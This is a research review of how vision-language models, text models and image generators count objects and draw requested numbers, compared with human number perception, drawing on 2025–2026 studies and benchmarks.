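| T2ICount (specialised) | 3% | 67.53 | 38% | 3.66 |
| TFOC (specialised) | 3% | 192.05 | 14% | 7.78 |
| PseCo (specialised) | 6% | 253.85 | 1% | 31.77 |

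The specialised counters often mistook the squares of a checkerboard background for objects. But PseCo's average error on the solids fell to about 6 when the researchers tuned its detection threshold on similar pictures, so the table makes PseCo look weaker than it is.

On the solids, asking for boxes and labels had a large effect on Claude's accuracy, a medium effect on Gemini's and no significant effect on GPT-5's. GPT-5's results also look like estimation. If all numbers from 8 to 40 were equally common, an estimator with a CV of 0.10 would be exact about 20% of the time and off by 1.9 on average, almost the same as GPT-5. Gemini's results fit an estimator less well. An estimator precise enough to be exact 80% of the time would rarely miss by more than one, and its average error would be about 0.2, half of Gemini's. Gemini was usually exact and sometimes off by several, as expected from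 counting with occasional slips.

On photographs, only Gemini improved significantly with the more structured prompts, and the effect was small.

### Marking objects

In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) let VLMs mark objects, as children do when they point. The model chooses coordinates, a program draws numbered tags there, and the model sees the tagged picture before it continues. In some tests, it can also zoom in, grey out counted objects or add a grid. The program never detects objects, so any mistake in finding them comes from the model.

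The researchers tested nine models on 682 pictures. This table shows how often each model gave the exact number of dots in 50 pictures with up to 60 dots each. Pointing error is the typical distance between a correct tag and its object, measured in thousandths of the picture's shorter side.

| Model | Answer only | Step by step in words | Tagging | Pointing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 98% | 94% | 1.6 |
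| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 96% | 96% | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 80% | 62% | 33.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 66% | 66% | 50% | 34.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54% | 66% | 28% | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52% | 22% | 38% | 11.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 40% | 18% | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48% | 28% | 36% | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36% | 58% | 50% | 5.1 |

Only Flash-Lite, a mid-tier model, improved with tagging. It went from being at least 80% accurate for up to 7 objects to being at least 80% accurate for up to 20. On one picture of 50 dots, it first answered 56. With the full set of tools, it turned on the grid, tagged 21 dots, then the other 29, and answered 50. Most models that pointed imprecisely got worse, but precise pointing is not enough to guarantee improvement, since Qwen3-VL-32B pointed fairly well and still did not improve.

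Tagging did not reliably help any model on photographs of 8 to 80 objects. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, only Qwen3-VL-32B clearly improved, from 66% to 79%. Seeing the tags hardly affected accuracy, since models that listed coordinates without seeing them drawn did as well or better in 11 of 15 comparisons.

Tagging made Flash-Lite exact more often, but its average error on the dots rose from 2.0 to 6.0, which means its wrong answers were off by about 3 dots when it answered directly and about 12 when it tagged. On a larger set of dot pictures, tagging raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy from 61% to 68% but also raised its average error from 1.6 to 17.5, because the model sometimes produced long runs of meaningless coordinates. People who lose their place while counting rarely make mistakes this large.

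A model that answers step by step sometimes estimates instead of counting. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote 30 step-by-step answers for pictures of 80 or more dots. In six, it tallied the dots row by row, and all six were exact. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added the estimates. These answers averaged 7.2 dots too low, and only eight were exact.

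### Which part of counting fails

Since the tags have known positions, Jia and colleagues could check them against principles from research on children's counting. Each object should get exactly one tag, the last tag should give the total, and the objects can be tagged in any order.

GPT-5 mini failed most clearly at pointing. For every 100 objects, it left 79 untagged and placed 32 tags where there was no object. Flash-Lite pointed much better, but in crowded photographs it skipped 38 of every 100 objects and tagged only about 4 twice. Children also skip objects more often than they count them twice.

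To test whether the models used their tags to get the total, the researchers secretly removed one correct tag after the first round. Gemini 3.7 Flash put it back 84% of the time and Flash-Lite 57%. Both usually answered with the number of tags visible at that point, so they were not just estimating a number and drawing that many tags. GPT-5 mini restored the missing tag only 33% of the time, and its answers often differed from its tag count.

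Models also rarely checked their work. Flash-Lite made a second round of tags in only 17% of cases. Removing the instruction to look for untagged objects raised its accuracy from 40% to 46%, because the instruction often led it to make a new estimate in words instead of inspecting the picture again.

To test the order principle, the researchers had models tag the same 68 pictures from top left to bottom right and in reverse. Flash-Lite got the same total both ways for 44% of the pictures, compared with 65% when it repeated the same order. Part of this gap arises because the reverse order is harder for Flash-Lite, but some remained when the researchers rotated the pictures instead of reversing the order. Gemini 3.7 Flash got the same total about equally often in both comparisons (86% and 87%).

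### Splitting a list into parts

Text has no locations to point at, but a list can be divided. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, separated lists of one repeated word into parts with vertical bars. They then told the model to write the count for each part before the total. Parts had 6 to 9 items for the open models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini. The table shows accuracy on the longest lists:

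| Model | Items | Whole list, answer only | Whole list, with steps | Split list, answer only | Split list, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

Most models needed both the bars and the written steps. Newer small models need less help with short lists. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters counted up to 20 items correctly 96% and 100% of the time, respectively.

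Hasani and colleagues traced the method inside Qwen2.5 7B in three stages:

1. The running count restarts at each bar, so the last item and last comma of a part encode the size of that part. Erasing their activations made the correct part count much less likely.
2. When the model writes the count for a part, attention heads copy it from those tokens, mainly in layers 19 to 23. One head in layer 22 matters most.
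3. When the model writes the total, it attends to the counts it has written and hardly at all to the original items.

To test the last stage, the researchers swapped the activations for one written count between two answers. In their example, one list had parts of 7, 4 and 8, totaling 19, and the other had parts of 5, 6 and 3, totaling 14. Swapping the middle counts changed the totals to 21 and 12, the correct sums with the 4 and 6 exchanged.

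Without written steps, the model counts each part separately but has nowhere to add the counts. In lists of 11 to 30 items, 44% of Llama's wrong answers equaled the size of the largest part.

Hasani and colleagues argue that splitting a list into small enough parts removes any fixed upper limit on counting, but their results for Qwen2.5 7B fall short of this. The model was right 95% of the time on 11 to 20 items, which usually make two parts. If each part were as easy to count in a longer list, six parts would give about 86% accuracy, but the model reached 24% on 41 to 50 items. Most of its errors came from miscounting the items within parts, not from adding the counts, so small parts become harder to count when the list is long.

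### Finding records in a long text

Shan and colleagues scattered 1 to 20 short records about cities through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count them. They compared 12 groups of models with and without reasoning. In the shortest passages without reasoning, median accuracy fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

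Even with reasoning, Ministral 3 8B had difficulty with long passages. It was right 97% of the time when five records were in a 1,000-token passage, but only 70% of the time when they were in a 20,000-token passage. If errors at each step were independent, the chance of an error per step rose from about 0.7% to 7%.

Shan and colleagues examined how Qwen3-8B and a small Gemma 4 model did the task. Without reasoning, some attention heads attend to all the records at once just before the model answers. With reasoning, the model lists the records one at a time, and before each entry some heads attend mainly to the next record. A simple classifier identified an item's position from Qwen's activations 98% of the time in the written list, but only 46% of the time in the records themselves.

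In lists without numbers, the researchers then replaced one entry's activations with those of the next entry. Qwen skipped ahead and wrote the record after the copied one in 24 of 30 trials, but in none of 30 control trials. This shows that the copied activations control where the model continues. But they also contain the city's name, so a model could find the next record from the last city without keeping count.

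Reasoning doesn't always help models count. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, compared ordinary models with their reasoning versions on long rows of identical symbols. The reasoning versions used several times as many tokens, but their counting limit barely rose and sometimes fell. This may be because the symbols are identical. A model counting cities can write down "Paris" and look for the next one, but it can't refer to the twentieth of fifty identical letters by name. Distinct colours similarly helped the VLMs that Budny and colleagues studied, and vertical bars in a list of identical words give a model positions it can refer to.

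### Exact counts and number perception

A correct answer from step-by-step counting is weak evidence of number perception, because the model may get the total from its own text. Shan and colleagues tested this by erasing activations just before Qwen gave its final answer. Erasing the activations for the records in the passage left accuracy at 97%, while erasing those for the list the model had written lowered it to 1%. The models that pointed precisely also took their totals from the tags.

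Such an answer does show that the model can tell items apart and count each one once. But a model can perform differently when it answers without visible steps. GPT-5 mini was reliable up to 7 dots when it answered directly but only up to 3 when it tagged them.

Psychologists prevent people from counting when they want to measure estimation. Hou and colleagues tried to do the same with models through prompts, in a study of letter and word sequences. They told models to count with visible markers, to count silently or not to count, or gave no instruction about counting. No model counted systematically unless explicitly told to. When models counted, they were better at producing a sequence of a given length than at naming the length of one they were shown. This gap was smaller when they did not count, which Hou and colleagues interpret as a sign that both tasks then rely on similar estimation.

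A prompt cannot guarantee that a model only estimates, because many models now do hidden reasoning before they answer. In tests by Jia and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash was reliable up to about 150 dots when told to reply with only a number. But it used a median of 3,146 hidden reasoning tokens at that size, and its provider does not let users turn reasoning off. Where the researchers could turn it off, the reliable range fell from 7 dots to 4 in Flash-Lite and from 7 to 2 in GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3.7 Flash's long reliable range is therefore not evidence that it has a more precise approximate number system than people do.

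## What scale and training change

A larger or better-trained model could name or draw the exact number more often, stay accurate up to larger numbers, or make errors more like a person's. These changes may not happen together. A model that learned to count perfectly would no longer resemble the approximate number system, because it would make no errors to compare with a person's.

### Current scores for naming

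The strongest models now answer about nine in ten everyday counting questions correctly. Roboflow, a computer-vision software company, tests models with questions such as how many capsules remain in a blister pack. In the November 2026 results of its *Object Counting Benchmark*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% at high reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% at low effort and GPT-6.2 Sol 90.1% at high effort. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max scored 80.6%.

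The steps between scores suggest that the test has only about 74 pictures, so the order of the top models means little. Reasoning helped some models more than others. In Roboflow's *Vision Evals*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 86.5% at low effort, a gain of six points, while Qwen4 Max gained only one.

Roboflow's five published examples have between 4 and 22 objects. Accuracy is much lower on larger sets. When Jia and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 for an answer without tagging the objects, it was right on 74% of photographs with 2 to 10 objects and 24% of those with 8 to 80.

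Rong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *UNICBench*, tested 21 models, mostly from 2025, on 5,508 questions about pictures, some of which show crowds, trees or shoals of fish. They told the models to reply with nothing but a number, and ran GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. The most accurate model was the largest version of InternVL3.5, with 241 billion parameters. This table compares it with an unbiased estimator that has a CV of 0.15:

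| | Exact | Within 10% | Within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 22% | 41% | 57% |
| Estimator | depends on the number | 50% | 82% |

The model was less precise than this estimator, although people would also do worse on photographs where objects hide one another. The model's average error was 1.9 for up to 10 objects, 10 for 11 to 100, and 356 for more than 100. Rong and colleagues found that most models typically undercounted but made a few huge overestimates. They suspect that models round when unsure.

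### Whether larger models name numbers better

Comparing models from one family is the fairest test of size, because they share a design and much of their training. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 2,480 questions, including five sizes of Qwen3.5 that can be compared here. The simple questions asked models to count up to 20 objects in a photograph. The dense pictures showed many symbols on a blank background. Two of the models use only some of their parameters for each token, as the second column shows.

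| Qwen3.5 model, total parameters | Parameters used per token | Exact, simple | Exact, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 81% | 2% |
| 9 billion | 9 billion | 87% | 3% |
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 91% | 5% |
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 91% | 9% |
| 27 billion | 27 billion | 91% | 20% |

Accuracy on simple pictures levelled off at about 91%. On the 100 dense pictures, the scores were 2%, 3% and 5%, with the 27-billion-parameter model highest. These scores are too close to rank the models on so few pictures, so they are only weak evidence that the number of parameters active for each token matters more than the total.

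Newer training helped more than size did. Increasing the older Qwen2.5-VL from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 76% to 81% on simple pictures but left it at 1% on dense ones. The newer Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters did better than both. Letting the Qwen3.5 models reason at length added 11 to 15 percentage points over all 20 kinds of question, including those that require comparing or adding sets.

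Newer models do not always count more accurately. *Count Anything at Any Granularity* (2026) compared general models with specialised counters and reported mean errors of 9.4 objects for GPT-4o, 7.8 for GPT-5, 8.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 for GPT-5.2.

### Current scores for drawing

Image generators are much less accurate than models that name numbers. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues asked several generators for 1 to 10 objects and had people count the results. The table gives the share of pictures with exactly the requested number, based on 80 pictures for each number up to five and 40 for each larger number:

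| Objects requested | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 71% | 58% | 55% | 58% | 65% | 13% |
| FLUX.1 pro | 88% | 76% | 58% | 58% | 38% | 20% | 53% | 5% |
| SD3.5-M with Flow-GRPO | 98% | 95% | 44% | 30% | 3% | 8% | 3% | 5% |

GPT-4o's exact range ends at about four, as it does in people. But its accuracy then stays nearly level up to nine and collapses at ten, whereas the accuracy of an estimator with a coefficient of variation of 0.15 would fall gradually from 50% at five to 26% at ten. Nine objects fit a three-by-three grid, which may be why GPT-4o and FLUX.1 pro did better at nine than at eight.

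Grids matter for larger numbers too. When Yue and Vance asked for 12 to 30 objects, 34% of Qwen-Image's pictures were complete grids, compared with 14% or less for the three other generators they checked. Qwen-Image drew the right number in 37% of its grids and 13% of its other pictures. Part of its lead over other models may therefore come from learning to arrange objects in grids.

*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems, including Gemini, Midjourney and Grok, on requests for 1 to 100 objects. The score is one minus the relative error, so a perfect count scores 1. The counts come from three object detectors and are weighted by the detectors' confidence, so even a picture with exactly the requested number can score below 1. No commercial system scored above 0.75 for 1 to 25 objects of one kind, or above 0.16 for 76 to 100. The open model FLUX.2 [dev] fell from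 0.56 for 1 to 25 objects to 0.37 for 26 to 50 and 0.08 for 76 to 100.

Under Weber's law, relative error stays constant and this score would stay level. Wadhwa and colleagues propose a model in which the error grows faster. Suppose that a picture has room for $M$ separate objects, that each of the $n$ requested objects lands in one of these places at random, and that objects in the same place merge. The expected number of objects lost is then roughly

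$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2M}$$

as long as $n$ is much smaller than $M$. With 100 places, a generator would lose about 2 of 20 objects and, by the exact formula, about 10 of 50. The relative error would double from 9% to 21%. The model also predicts that regular arrangements reduce the loss, and prompts that asked for a grid did score higher (0.45) than prompts for a scene or a random arrangement (0.31 and 0.32). It cannot explain why some generators draw too many objects or return to a favourite number.

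The decline above 50 objects is uncertain because the detectors miss objects in crowds, and people disagree about them too. Automatic scoring causes problems even on easier pictures. In *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026), 2,280 generated pictures scored 79.3% when people judged them, and 83.5% or 85.0%, depending on the prompt, when the open model Gemma 3n did. The model agreed with people on only 83% to 84% of the individual pictures.

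### Zhao's scaling experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested whether more data or a larger model would teach a generator to draw the right number of objects. They again used synthetic pictures, each with a known number of line drawings at random positions. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 500,000 pictures, and each set covered the numbers 1 to 50 evenly.

They fine-tuned three generators on each set: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8 billion) and FLUX.1-dev (12 billion). They used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them, for up to 10,000 steps. Then they asked each model for 1 to 50 rabbits, which were not in the training pictures, and counted the rabbits with a detector that was exact on 99.8% of similar test pictures. This table gives the mean error in objects:

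| Training pictures | Medium, 2.5 billion | Large, 8 billion | FLUX.1-dev, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.88 | 4.04 | 4.30 |
| 5,000 | 4.38 | 3.73 | 4.30 |
| 50,000 | 4.67 | 4.07 | 4.27 |
| 100,000 | 4.68 | 5.21 | 4.05 |
| 500,000 | 4.80 | 5.23 | 4.53 |

Training on the first thousand pictures cut the error by about 70%, and adding another 499,000 did not reduce it further. Exact accuracy stayed below 23% throughout, even on the training pictures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that scaling fails and that the architecture of diffusion models sets the limit.

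The early gain came mostly from large requests. For 30 to 50 rabbits, the Medium model was off by 31 on average before fine-tuning, which means it drew about nine when asked for forty. After fine-tuning on a thousand pictures, it was off by about eight. For 1 to 9 rabbits, its error fell only from 1.2 to 1.0. The thousand pictures apparently taught the model that large number words call for many objects, but not how many objects each word means.

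### Whether the experiment shows that scaling fails

The experiment varied how diverse the training pictures were but kept the amount of training the same. At 64 pictures per step, 10,000 steps use 640,000 pictures, which is 640 passes through a set of 1,000 but only about one pass through a set of 500,000. Zhao and colleagues report the Medium model at its best point, after 3,000 steps, when it had trained on at most 192,000 pictures, fewer than half of the largest set.

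The comparison of sizes has a similar weakness. FLUX.1-dev comes from a different developer than the two Stable Diffusion models, and Zhao and colleagues attribute its slight lead to its different pretraining. Only Medium and Large can be compared reasonably fairly. Their exact accuracy on random arrangements was almost identical, at 18.4% and 18.8%.

The larger model did better, however, when Zhao and colleagues trained the models on pictures in which the objects filled a grid in order from the top left. Exact accuracy rose to 41.2% for Medium, 52.7% for Large and 35.5% for FLUX.1-dev. On these grids, a model can learn one fixed layout per number. With random positions, it has to learn what all the different arrangements of thirty objects have in common. The same light training worked much better on the grids, so the number of training steps alone does not explain the failure on random positions.

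The models also could not recognise numbers. Zhao and colleagues added noise to a picture of rabbits, had FLUX.1-dev remove it under each of 50 prompts, from "1 rabbit" to "50 rabbits", and took the prompt that worked best as the model's answer. The answer was right 2.5% of the time, and 3.3% after fine-tuning on 5,000 pictures, compared with 2% for guessing. This test may be too insensitive, because one extra rabbit changes the denoising error very little.

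The experiment is good evidence that brief fine-tuning does not teach a generator exact number, even with perfect labels. It is much weaker evidence about pretraining, where a model learns all its weights from far more data. Comparisons of finished models are also inconclusive. In tests by Yue and Vance, Qwen-Image, with 20 billion parameters, followed requests for large numbers best, but FLUX.1-dev did worse than the older and much smaller SDXL.

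### Practice on simple pictures

Training that targets counting has clearer benefits for models that name numbers. Che and colleagues, who fine-tuned three VLMs on 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons, also tested them on more realistic pictures. One set consisted of generated photographs of animals, cars and people, and the other, PixMo-Count, of real photographs. This table shows how the exact accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose with each part of the method:

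| Training | Generated photographs | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 58.8% |
| Practice on dots and polygons | 79.8% | 61.7% |
| Also rewarding attention to the objects | 82.3% | 63.3% |
| Also sharpening the attention of the counting heads | 84.8% | 64.2% |

Practice alone produced slightly more than half of the gain. The rest came from changes to attention heads previously identified as important for counting. The other two VLMs improved less evenly. Qwen3-VL-8B gained eight points on real photographs but only two on generated ones, and LLaVA-1.5-7B gained six points on generated photographs and one on real ones. The generated set has only about 180 photographs, so two points are about four photographs.

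This skill transferred to new kinds of pictures and, in Qwen3-VL-8B, partly to numbers above ten. The tiny VLM that Pang and colleagues trained from scratch showed no such transfer. One difference is that Qwen3-VL's pretraining had already included larger numbers of objects, so the later training may have improved an existing skill.

Training the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO seems to have improved its counting little beyond the numbers it was trained on. Flow-GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that rewards a generator for pictures that match the prompt. The training probably used GenEval, a test whose counting prompts stop at four. The trained model drew four objects correctly 95% of the time and seven objects 3% of the time. Without scores from before this training, it is unclear how much of the pattern the training caused.

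### Training models to point

Another approach is to teach a model to find every object before giving the total. The open Molmo models learned to do this from PixMo, a dataset that pairs questions about pictures with points on the objects. Deng and colleagues credit this training with a large improvement in accuracy.

Pointing gives a model more to learn from. If it answers only "seven" when there are eight cups, the training signal doesn't show which cup it missed. If it must also mark each cup, training can correct that omission. Rong and colleagues likewise blame the weak results of current VLMs partly on training that rewards describing a picture but rarely marks individual objects. They also blame image tokens that compress small objects too much and training data with few crowded scenes.

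A model that has learned to point counts serially, so its training does not give it a better sense of approximate number.

### Linking numbers in pictures and text

Pang's group argues that a VLM learns separate number scales for pictures and text. If so, training models to match quantities across the two formats might help, as the group's tiny VLM learned to do with stones and letters.

An experiment could train the model to name at most 49 stones and also give it matching practice with up to 99 items. If only the missing link prevents it from naming 60 stones, the practice should help, because the model can match 60 stones to 60 letters and already has an answer for 60 letters. If it still fails, something else must limit it, such as how it adds up the stones or which answers it has learned to give about pictures.

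### Whether errors become more human

A little training can make a weak model more like the ANS, much better at estimating but still unable to count reliably. After Che's training, LLaVA-1.5-7B named the exact number in 60% of the generated photographs, up from 54%, and the share of its answers within one of the right number rose from 66% to 91%.

Zhao's fine-tuning had a similar effect on image generators. Dividing the mean errors by the average number requested gives these relative errors:

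| Rabbits requested | Medium, before | Medium, 1,000 pictures | FLUX.1-dev, before | FLUX.1-dev, 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | 38% | 15% | 28% | 12% |
| 20–29 | 58% | 14% | 36% | 13% |
| 30–50 | 78% | 21% | 66% | 20% |

Before fine-tuning, the relative error grew steeply with the number. Afterwards it was close to the human level and much flatter, as Weber's law predicts. The fine-tuning pictures contained every number equally often, so roughly proportional errors can develop even when large numbers are not rarer than small ones. But these average errors may also include consistent undercounting.

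Stronger models move away from the human pattern. On the dense pictures in HoloCount, Gemini 3.1 Pro was exact 49% of the time, within 5% of the true number 79% of the time, and within 10% only 82% of the time. If its errors followed a bell curve with 79% of answers within 5%, about 99% would be within 10%. Instead, its answers were either almost right or far off. Its mean error was 10.5 symbols. If the pictures had about 100 symbols each, as the size of the other models' errors suggests, the worst 18% of its answers were off by about 50 on average.

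Older models' estimates have a wider and smoother spread. Qwen3-VL-32B was within 5% of the true number on 19% of the dense pictures and within 10% on 32%, which is roughly what a broad spread of estimates would produce. It was less accurate than Gemini but closer to how a person estimates, although it may have consistently undercounted.

*Count Anything at Any Granularity* shows the same contrast. Gemini 3 Pro had a lower mean error than GPT-5 (5.5 versus 7.8) but a much higher root-mean-square error (27 versus 15), which a few very large mistakes can raise sharply. An estimator's mistakes on large sets would be more even in size. Gemini's pattern looks more like counting that usually succeeds but sometimes goes wrong partway through.

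Better models can also fail on numbers that people see at a glance. Deng and colleagues gave models altered pictures, such as a cat with three legs or a lobster with one claw, and asked them to count the legs or claws. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 73.6%, and many models scored between 20% and 40%, probably because they answered with the usual number. When asked about objects that were not in the picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered zero only 55% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B did so 96%. An approximate sense of number would not cause these mistakes, since it is most precise for the smallest sets.
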